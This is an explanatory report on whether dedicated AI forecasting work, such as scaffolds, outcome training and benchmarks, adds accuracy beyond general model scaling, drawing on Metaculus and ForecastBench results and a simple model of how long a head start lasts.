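# Whether dedicated AI forecasting work adds anything beyond general capability scaling

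## The question and the measures of forecasting accuracy

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a company listing its shares by March, petrol reaching a certain price in April or a particular party winning an election. It is a form of judgmental forecasting, in which a forecaster gathers evidence, reasons about it and gives a probability. Statistical forecasting instead uses a formula to extend a series of past data. Judgmental forecasting was human work until a few years ago. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too, and have broadly improved with each generation.

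Most of that improvement came from general capability scaling, in which developers give general models more computing power, more data and better training. Scaling improves forecasting along with coding, translation and many other skills, even when nobody is aiming at forecasting. A smaller number of startups, hobbyists and research institutes do dedicated forecasting work, meant to improve AI forecasting in particular. The question is what this work adds if the next general model will forecast better anyway.

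The question is about what grantmakers call additionality, the difference a piece of work or a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. A modest improvement that general progress would take ten years to deliver has much more additionality than a tool that forecasts far better than today's chatbots but that an ordinary chatbot will match within months.

### From a question to a probability

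In spring 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and for bots, asked, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Anthropic is the company that makes Claude, and the designation is a label the US government can put on suppliers it regards as a security risk. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the platform's own simple bots handle such questions. The software first gets a summary of recent articles from a news search service. It then puts the summary in a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the background, the exact criteria for a Yes and the day's date. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in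 Yes, before giving a probability on the last line of its answer.

The software repeats this five times and submits a single combined figure. Suppose the five runs give 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80%, and the bot submits the median, 60%. The question closes an hour and a half after it opened, and nobody can change a forecast after that. The 60% could be scored only once the question had resolved, in this case as Yes.

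A plain model is a general model that forecasts with a short standard prompt and at most a simple news search. Purpose-built systems do more. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes how a system from the startup FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster said 5 to 10%. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can tell whether they are right until 2040.

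### Four kinds of dedicated work

FutureSearch's system is a scaffold, which is software that directs a model's research, runs the model several times and combines or adjusts its answers. Some developers call this a "harness". A developer can put a newer model into an old scaffold as soon as the model is released, so the scaffold's benefit may carry over from one generation to the next. The benefit may also disappear if the newer model can plan its own searches and check its own reasoning without the scaffold's direction.

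Training changes the model itself. To train a model on outcomes, developers have it forecast questions whose answers they can check, and use reinforcement learning to reward it according to how well its probabilities matched what happened. The gain is limited to that model, so when a better general model appears, the developer has to pay for the training again or fall behind.

Work on data and evaluation produces question sets, benchmarks, tournaments and new human forecasts for comparison. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), for example, combines a leaderboard of general models run on a fixed prompt with bot tournaments that pay out $175,000 a year. A benchmark improves forecasts only indirectly, by letting developers see which of their changes help. The laboratories that build general models can use it too, so money for evaluation may speed up progress in general models as much as in specialised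 ones.

The remaining kind is tools that fit forecasts to the decisions users have to make. A ministry weighing a policy wants conditional forecasts of what will happen if it acts and if it does not, along with the reasoning behind them. FutureSearch, Preseen and a third startup, Mantic, all sell conditional forecasts. How much of this support general models will provide without being asked is a separate question from how accurate they will become, and an answer about scaffolds may not apply to it.

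### Brier, peer and head-to-head scores

Any claim that dedicated work adds something needs a measure of accuracy. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A bot that forecasts a 60% chance of Yes scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the answer is Yes and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is No. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so an average above 0.25 is worse than that.

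The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". Under a simpler rule, where the score is just the probability given to the actual outcome, forecasters can raise their average score by exaggerating. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one in six chance would average 0.72 under the simpler rule by saying 17%, but 0.80 by saying 5%. The logarithmic score behind all of Metaculus's measures, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper.

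The peer score compares forecasters on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Higher is better, and the scores of all participants on a question add up to zero. The table adds two invented rivals for the 60% bot: a professional who forecasts 80% and a participant who forecasts 50%.

| Forecaster | Probability of Yes | Brier if Yes | Peer if Yes | Brier if No | Peer if No |
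|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 60% | 0.16 | −5.3 | 0.36 | +23.5 |
| Professional | 80% | 0.04 | +37.9 | 0.64 | −80.5 |
| Undecided participant | 50% | 0.25 | −32.6 | 0.25 | +57.0 |

The head-to-head score is the peer score between two participants or teams only. If the event happens, it is

100 × ln(p₁ / p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two sides gave to it. For the bot against the professional this is 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8), or −28.8. If the event does not happen, the formula takes the probabilities of No, and the bot gets 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = +69.3. On yes-or-no questions the averages have a plain reading: a side that averages −20 has typically put about 18% less probability on what happened than its opponent did, and a side that averages −1 has put about 1% less.

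Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if right but loses a further 230 points on the head-to-head scale if wrong. The same move barely changes the Brier score. Under logarithmic scoring, a few questions can therefore decide a tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus's human professionals beat the best bots on 64% of their shared questions but finished only slightly ahead on average, because the bots' wins were by larger margins.

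### The human yardstick, and why question sets do not mix

The idea of such professionals comes from research on human judgment. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts, and in 2005 he reported that they were barely more accurate than chance. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock later described a small group of people who were good at forecasting, whom he called superforecasters. The word now refers to anyone with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters. Metaculus picks its own group, the Pro Forecasters, for their results on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

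Published scores for superforecasters, bots and plain models can't simply be compared in one table, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. On questions where the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who knew the exact odds would average a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Where the true chance is 40%, the same forecaster would average 0.24, almost as bad as always answering 50%, even though no forecaster could expect to do better.

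The effect is large enough to hide the differences that matter here. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven of the platform's own analyses and about 80 outside works, quotes two Brier scores for superforecasters. One is 0.081, from the leaderboard of ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. The other is 0.111, from a test on two rounds of the same benchmark's questions. The gap between these two scores is larger than the gap between superforecasters and the general model GPT-4.5 on the leaderboard.

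Peer scores adjust for the difficulty of the questions, but they depend on how good the other forecasters are. The winning bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament averaged 18.9 points against 173 bots. The combined forecast of the Metaculus community averages 14.8 against ordinary users of the site, so the bot's higher score does not mean it is better than the crowd.

The benchmarks also differ in set-up. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, half of them generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and its baseline models get no news. FutureEval has hand-picked questions of several types, and its plain models get news and five attempts. Straight-line projections in May 2026 had AI matching the best humans on ForecastBench in November 2026, and plain models passing the Pros on FutureEval around June 2027. Metaculus attributed part of the gap between these dates to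 the differences in method. Measuring what a scaffold or training run adds requires comparing it with a plain model on the same questions, at the same time and against the same opponents.

### Why anyone wants it early

Good human forecasts are scarce. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only questions that draw a crowd. A forecast that costs $8 and takes five minutes can serve decisions that would never justify hiring a team. De Neufville (2026) adds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a single probability is seldom much help to a decision-maker, who needs to compare many alternatives and know what would shift the odds. Machines can provide both kinds of information in bulk.

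The case for having good automated forecasting soon rests largely on its use in decisions about AI. Governments, laboratories and foundations are making these decisions now, while the technology is changing quickly. Alexander argues that people in AI safety already take forecasts seriously and would promptly use good automated ones in policy and grantmaking. The same essay concedes that both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026, the best of them gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year.

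This question draws on an older idea, differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that even if people will eventually develop most of the technologies they can, the order still matters. Society should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turned this into a principle for funders and governments, centred on relative timing. AI forecasting seems protective, since it might help people anticipate dangers, but whether the principle applies depends on additionality. If good forecasting is a by-product of general models, it arrives at the same time as the capabilities it was supposed to warn about. Dedicated work that the next model overtakes leaves the order almost unchanged, and work that also made general models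 more capable would speed up both forecasting and those capabilities. The principle supports funding only where the work advances forecasting ahead of the rest of AI and someone uses the extra time.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close in accuracy to tell which is better. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which humans and bots answer the same fifty or so questions, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the summer Cup, the first AI to win any Metaculus Cup. Luck can strongly affect the rankings with so few questions, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, likened such results to exhibition matches.

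Metaculus's direct comparison is stricter because it sets a team of the ten top bots against a team of ten Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 head-to-head points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. The 2026 difference is well within chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring, for example, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

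ForecastBench supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the institute had last polled its superforecasters in 2024 and had to adjust for the change in questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It cites its own client work, which it admits is a small sample, and the wide lead that Metaculus's Pros held in earlier seasons. The spring and summer results have since made the second point out of date.

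Parity with people does not show how much dedicated work contributed to it. Other developers built all ten bots on the spring team, which included none of Metaculus's own plain-model bots. In May Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of general model progress, and in November Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind the specialised ones.

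## Theory: what a head start is worth and when it lasts

The estimates of nine months and six months convert a gain in accuracy into time. A simple model shows how the conversion works and why a funder can't judge what the work was worth from the number of months alone.

Let b(t) be the average score of the best plain model t months from now, and suppose it rises by r points a month:

b(t) = b₀ + rt

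Dedicated work adds u(t) points, so a purpose-built system scores b(t) + u(t). Plain models take u/r months to gain u points, which gives the lead in months:

lead = u / r

The examples below use u = 8 and r = 0.9, because Metaculus found scaffold gains of 5 to 11 points in a 2025 tournament while plain models improved by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, an 8-point gain is a lead of 8.9 months, and gains of 5 and 11 points are leads of 5.6 and 12.2 months.

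The benefit of a nine-month lead can last longer than nine months. After nine months, plain models will score what the purpose-built system scores today, but its developer will have put a newer model into the scaffold. If the scaffold still adds 8 points, the lead is still nine months. The total benefit therefore depends on how u changes over time, and can be measured in point-months, where one point-month is a gain of one point for one month.

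### Five paths for the same eight points

If the scaffold adds 8 points to every new model, three years bring 8 × 36 = 288 point-months.

Suppose instead that each generation of models can do more of the scaffold's work unaided, so that the gain halves every 12 months, from 8 points at the start to 4 after one year and 2 after two. Summed over all future time, the gain is 8 × 12 / ln 2, or about 138 point-months, of which 121 fall within the first three years.

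If a developer trains a model on outcomes and then stops, the model's score stays fixed. Plain models close the gap by 0.9 points a month and catch up after 8.9 months. The total benefit is the area of a triangle, u²/2r, or about 36 point-months, where u is the initial lead in points and r is the number of points by which it shrinks each month.

If another team would have built an equally good scaffold four months later, the funder's contribution is 8 points for four months, or 32 point-months, even if the scaffold keeps adding 8 points for a decade.

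Finally, stronger models may make better use of a scaffold, which would increase u. If u grows by 2 points a year, the total over three years is 396 point-months, and the lead at the end is more than 15 months.

| Path of the gain | Gain after one year | Point-months in the first year | Point-months in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 2 points a year | 10 | 108 | 396 |
| Constant | 8 | 96 | 288 |
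| Halves every 12 months | 4 | 69 | 121 |
| Trained model, never retrained | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Others would do it 4 months later | 0 | 32 | 32 |

In these examples, competition reduces the benefit of a head start more than obsolescence does. If the gain halves every year, the three-year benefit is 58% smaller than if the gain stayed constant, while a rival four months behind makes it 89% smaller. With both, the total is 29 point-months, barely less than with the rival alone. A funder who knows that a rival is close therefore learns little more of use by finding out how durable the scaffold is.

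The measured gap between a purpose-built system and a plain model can thus overstate additionality, but it can also understate it. Suppose a funder pays for a large set of forecasting questions and a general laboratory trains its next plain model on them. The gap shrinks and u seems to have decayed, even though the new model owes some of the improvement in its forecasts to the question set. The right comparison is with the plain model that would have existed without the question set, which nobody can observe.

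### Absorption and the Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) made the best-known argument for expecting a head start to decay. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

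Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the supply of computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project" far more of it becomes available. Building in human knowledge helps early on, but the gains level off, and it can make a system harder to adapt to the general methods that overtake it.

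Many forecasting scaffolds contain hand-built knowledge of this kind. Good human forecasters look up how often similar events have happened, consider reasons for both outcomes and check their first answer, so developers write software that makes a model take the same steps in that order. Early chat models needed this software because they had no search tool and answered immediately. Newer models take many of these steps without being told to.

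*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that this will continue. It describes future forecasting systems that don't follow a fixed series of steps but still use base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, when they seem useful, as a person does.

The essay also gives a commercial reason why a head start would fade. AI companies have strong incentives to build agents that can work for longer and use software made for people, and such agents will also forecast better. Forethought advises people who want to improve AI forecasting not to compete with these companies in building such agents.

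Sutton's history does not give a half-life, though. Speech recognition took decades to switch to statistical methods. If forecasting scaffolds became obsolete at that pace, a constant gain would be a good approximation for the next three years. Language models have changed much faster than speech recognisers did, so faster absorption is plausible, but the 12 months in the example above is an assumption.

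### Complementarity, scarce data and slow feedback

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The Bitter Lesson, applied to scaffolds, implies that they are substitutes for better models. They may also be complements. A scaffold that gathers 200 sources helps little if the model misreads them, and helps more as the model gets better at weighing them.

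Metaculus expects scaffold gains to compound with model gains, so that purpose-built systems improve faster than plain models. One pattern in its tournaments fits this. The choice of model mattered most in the first four seasons, and differences between scaffolds became visible only in fall 2025, when 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers used a frontier model (one of the most capable available). But the same pattern would appear if good scaffolds had always added 8 points and larger differences between models had hidden that gain.

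In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Forethought makes a broader case for complementarity, arguing that better models have raised the return on dedicated work. It says that two years earlier, the quality of the underlying models was the main obstacle to tools that help people work out what is true. By 2026, a shortage of development effort had become a bigger obstacle, because existing models were good enough for a number of useful tools that nobody had built.

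The article predicts that the obstacles will change again as AI automates research and software development. Anyone with a large computing budget could then quickly use it to build a strong tool. In the model, u might stay large while the delay before somebody else builds the same thing keeps shrinking. The article adds that investors are probably already interested in forecasting tools.

Feedback is slower in forecasting than in most things that general models learn. A model that writes code can run it and find out within seconds whether it works, but a forecast about next year takes a year to check. The 2024 essay from Forethought divides the problem by time horizon:

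- For questions about tomorrow's news, AI systems can write questions, forecast them and resolve them in bulk, which gives enough data to train in a great deal of intuition.
- For events one to twelve months away, there is enough data to learn which kinds of reasoning work better, but too little to train in many intuitions that nobody can put into words.
- Beyond a year there are no outcomes to train on, and developers have to rely on human feedback, guided by experiments on shorter questions.

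General models may therefore catch up with dedicated work on short-range forecasting sooner than on long-range forecasting. Dedicated work on long-range questions could keep its advantage for longer, but its developers would also need longer to show that they had one.

To avoid waiting for new events, developers can train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on what happened afterwards. This is difficult because publishers update old web pages, so an article with an early date may contain later news. A developer who wants to train a large model on text in chronological order must also decide to do so before an expensive training run begins. In 2026 Forethought suggested that work on such data, including models with strict cut-off dates, might be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting. More AI labour may not speed up data collection as much as it speeds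 up programming, since some kinds of data accumulate only as fast as people produce them.

### Whether the lesson counts against training on outcomes

Training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions is a form of learning, which Sutton names, along with search, as one of the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation. Developers don't have to tell the model to look up base rates, because training strengthens whatever habits earn good scores. Forethought also counts automatic question-writing as a use of computation, because more computing power yields more questions to train on.

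Forecasting is only partly comparable to Go, where a program can play another million games against itself and get a definite result from each. Computing power can produce more questions about last month's news, but not more events for them to cover. A thousand questions about one election largely test the same outcome, so the useful information grows more slowly than the number of questions.

If training on outcomes does scale, general laboratories have a reason to do it themselves, with far more computing power than a startup has. Plain models would then forecast better and the specialist's lead would disappear, even though the method had worked. The risk with a good training method is therefore that others would have funded it anyway, whereas hand-built procedures risk becoming useless. A specialist who retrains for each new generation of models can at least reuse the questions and the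 training method.

Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" applies most to a scaffold's fixed sequence of steps, and much less to the parts that improve as computing gets cheaper. For example, running a model 20 times and combining the answers turns computation into accuracy, and so does letting it read ten times as many sources.

### A ceiling on predictability

In all five paths, scores can rise without limit. If instead no forecaster can average more than C, dedicated work can add at most C − b(t), which shrinks toward zero as plain models approach C. If most events are nearly unpredictable, C is low and all good forecasters soon score close to it.

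The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. Their reason is "irreducible error", which remains because the events themselves are partly random. They concede that the prediction is not fully precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

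Reeves (2026), in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, reaches a similar view from a study in which he and several co-authors compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models. The markets were only slightly better at predicting American football, baseball and film revenues. Reeves thinks that most events people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting them in the next couple of years. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that politics has a further difficulty because governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain.

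In a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that he had found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. He answered Reeves in a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, which gives about 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

His main objection is that sport is a poor guide to politics. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch predictable games. In the sports data, prediction markets improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, the professionals improved on it by 0.13, about three times as much. Reeves and his co-authors partly anticipated this objection by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. But the difference between 0.04 and 0.13 is still good evidence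 that geopolitics leaves more room for skill than sport does.

It is harder to say how much room is left above the best humans. Alexander offers three guesses on a scale where the best plain model scores about 20, the best purpose-built system 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, the limit would be 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, the limit would be 65. A comparison with chess programs gives 85. If a market put 50% on an event that later happened, forecasters at these three limits would on average have put 54%, 56% and 62% on it. All three limits are based on analogies with progress elsewhere, and none measures how random world events are.

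A ceiling on scores would have to be low to matter soon. Suppose a plain model scores 20 points and improves by 0.9 a month, and a scaffold adds 8 points, or as many as the ceiling allows. A ceiling of 40, roughly the level of the best human teams, would start to shrink the scaffold's gain after 13 months and remove it after 22. The total gain over three years would fall from 288 point-months without a ceiling to 142. A ceiling of 56 would reduce it only to 277.

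In practice, progress would probably slow more gradually as it neared a limit, and the lead in months would then become misleading. If plain models were improving by only 0.1 points a month and the scaffold added one point, the lead would be ten months, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in accuracy.

Alexander expected a good indication of who is right by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028. AI's parity with people at the end of 2026 does not settle the disagreement, because both sides expected AI to get that far.

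### When a lead of months matters

Point-months treat every month alike, but some months contain much more important decisions than others. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that markets will produce most valuable AI tools soon after they become possible, so nobody can expect to speed one up by decades. The possible speed-up may be a few weeks for the most profitable tools and many months or even years for neglected ones. The paper argues that an improvement can be worthwhile even if the next generation of models will make it obsolete, provided it comes during a critical period or helps to produce something lasting, such as training data. Even a short speed-up could also be enough to change the order in which technologies arrive, which is the aim of differential technological development.

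Short AI timelines are an example of a critical period. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The group wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If its forecast is right, governments and laboratories have only months to decide on either.

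A forecasting system that came into use in December 2026 with a nine-month lead would give these decision-makers accuracy that plain models would not reach until around September 2027. If only the first year counted, a constant gain would be worth 96 point-months and one that halved every year would be worth 69, so durability would matter much less than it does over three years. A rival four months behind would still take away two-thirds of the constant gain. Taking six months to build and deploy a scaffold would halve the constant gain from 96 point-months to 48.

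Rapid AI progress may also shorten the lead. The November forecast rests mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If forecasting accuracy also improved twice as fast, r would be 1.8 points a month, and 8 points would be a lead of 4.4 months. But AI would change more in each of those months, so being a few months ahead could matter more than it does now.

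Nobody can be sure when the critical period will fall. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Even under the group's most aggressive model at that time, the AI-driven acceleration that it inferred from METR's estimate in November had less than a 4% chance. A funder who prepares only for decisions in 2027 may therefore build tools that are obsolete by the time the important decisions come, while one who plans for the 2030s may be too late for them.

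### The size and decay of u

Theory does not determine how large u is or how fast it decays. Comparing a purpose-built system with the same underlying model used on its own gives the size of u at one date. Measuring the decay requires repeating that comparison over several generations of models. The gap should widen with each generation if scaffolds and better models are complements, and narrow if models are learning to do the scaffolds' work themselves. A low ceiling would also narrow the gap, so identifying the cause would require knowing whether plain models were still improving.

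## How closely forecasting accuracy follows general model progress

The best evidence on whether plain models are still improving comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. Each benchmark gives many models the same prompt, so differences in score come mostly from the models themselves.

### The ForecastBench trend

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models at launch. The best, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, were only about as accurate as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience. That public median ranked second on the leaderboard at the time, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025).

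A model released in 2025 could not have answered the 2024 questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, it judges difficulty by how wrong the market was. For questions generated from data series, it uses a statistical model that separates a question's difficulty from the forecasters' skill.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 0.131 on the adjusted scale, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 0.101. That is an improvement of 0.016 points a year, the same rate Bastani and colleagues estimate for leading models in general. Superforecasters score 0.081. GPT-4.5's score is 60% of the way from the score for always answering 50% to a perfect score, and the superforecasters' score is 68% of the way.

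*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) illustrates the trend with two models a year apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102. But xAI let Grok search the web and the social network X and run Python code, and averaged eight of its forecasts for each question. Some of the 0.015-point difference may come from this simple scaffold rather than from a better model.

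How Grok compares with the trend also depends on the starting point. GPT-4.5, the previous leader, was released eight months before Grok's test and was 0.020 points behind the superforecasters. Grok was 0.017 behind, a gain of 0.003 points, whereas the trend predicted about 0.011.

GPT-4.5 was hard to beat partly because it copied market forecasts. On the leaderboard behind these figures, models receive the current market forecast for each question that comes from a prediction market or forecasting platform. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying an accurate forecast earns a good score whatever the model's own ability, and leaves later models little room to improve. On the institute's baseline leaderboard, which doesn't provide market forecasts, models have improved more than twice as fast on market questions.

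| ForecastBench questions | Improvement in Brier points a year |
|---|---|
| All questions, market prices shown | 0.016 |
| Questions from data series | 0.020 |
| Market questions, prices shown | 0.015 |
| Market questions, no prices | 0.036 |

A scaffold's apparent value depends on which of these rates is used. A gain of 0.01 Brier points equals seven and a half months of model progress at 0.016 points a year, but just over three months at 0.036.

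### The FutureEval trend

Metaculus runs its plain models on most of its open questions and calculates a skill score for each model from their head-to-head scores against one another, with GPT-4o set at 0. It counts only forecasts from a model's first year of forecasting, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages. It then plots the skill scores against release dates and fits a line to the models that advanced the frontier of accuracy. The slope of this line is the 0.9 points a month in the earlier examples.

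The highest model scores listed in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* are 19.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 18.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16.1 for GPT-5.1, all released in November 2025. A straight line from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5 rises by 1.1 points a month, slightly more than the fitted trend. The list leaves out Gemini 3.1, a newer model that was in the lead by May 2026 according to Astral Codex Ten, and includes no later top scores, so these scores can't be used to tell whether models released in the second half of 2026 have kept up the pace.

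Fitting the line only to frontier models makes sense if users choose the best plain model available, but it makes progress look smoother than it was. The fit leaves out disappointing releases, and when several models are about equally good, chance decides which one gets the record score.

Progress was uneven across OpenAI's releases. At their standard settings, o3 (April 2025) scored 13.6, GPT-5 (August) 13.7 and GPT-5.1 (November) 13.7, although the trend would have added six points over those seven months. The amount of reasoning at the standard setting differs between models, but the high-reasoning versions did not improve steadily either. They scored 14.5, 13.6 and 16.1, and GPT-5.2, released in December, scored only 13.4. The frontier kept rising because models from Anthropic and Google overtook OpenAI's.

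With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 also scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.1, in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament (8.6 points to 11.3). At the standard setting, it scored higher (6.5 to 4.6). The 95% confidence intervals for the high-reasoning versions overlap widely, at 5.1 to 12.1 for GPT-5.2 and 7.2 to 15.5 for GPT-5.1. An error of four points either way equals more than four months of progress on the trend. A season has about 300 questions, too few to rank models released within a few months of each other, so a single newer model scoring below an older one is weak evidence of a slowdown.

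### More reasoning for each forecast

Many models can reason for longer before they answer, which uses more computation and costs more. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference and the eight results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the results are not fully independent because all the models answered the same questions.

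The size of the benefit is much less certain. The table compares the gains in the spring tournament with those on the FutureEval leaderboard, which also covers other questions.

| Model | Gain from higher reasoning, spring 2026 | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.8 (from 4.6 to 11.3) | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7 (from 6.2 to 8.9) | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 (from 6.5 to 8.6) | – |
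| o3 | – | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | – | −0.1 |

The spring result for GPT-5.1 would equal seven and a half months of general progress. The four models with both versions listed on the leaderboard gain an average of 1.5 points, which equals less than two months of general progress.

The gain comes from both general progress and spending. General training gave these models the ability to benefit from longer reasoning, which GPT-4o lacks, and using that ability only requires paying for more computation. Neither is dedicated forecasting work, because anyone can choose the higher reasoning setting on the day a model comes out. A fair test of a scaffold therefore compares it with a plain model at the same setting, so that the scaffold isn't credited with gains that come from longer reasoning.

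Some of FutureEval's improvement of 0.9 points a month comes from spending more on each forecast, because its trend line starts with a model that answered immediately and ends with models that reason at length. Progress could slow if still longer reasoning brings smaller gains or costs more than users will pay.

### Where more capable models forecast worse

Release dates are only a rough guide to general ability. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used a more direct measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard benchmarks. They compared how about 28 models ranked on this index with how they ranked in forecasting. On yes-or-no questions, the rank correlation was +0.45, where +1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. More capable models therefore tended to forecast better, with many exceptions.

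These questions were about simulated worlds. The researchers had AI players compete in Freeciv, an empire-building strategy game, and stopped each game partway through. They then gave the models a written report on the state of the world and asked what would happen next. A yes-or-no question might be whether the Romans would have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. For a matching question about how much money they would have, the model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers graded these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

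More capable models gave better distributions for the nearest dates (correlation +0.67) but worse ones for the most distant dates (correlation −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. They gave the models 60 steps of growth as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. The more capable models recognised the exponential growth and raised their upper percentiles to follow it, so those percentiles were far too high once cases fell. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with linear growth and kept the same kind of sudden drop, the more capable models again forecast better than the less capable ones. The failure therefore requires both fast growth and a reversal.

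| Series | Correlation between general ability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, most distant dates | −0.42 |
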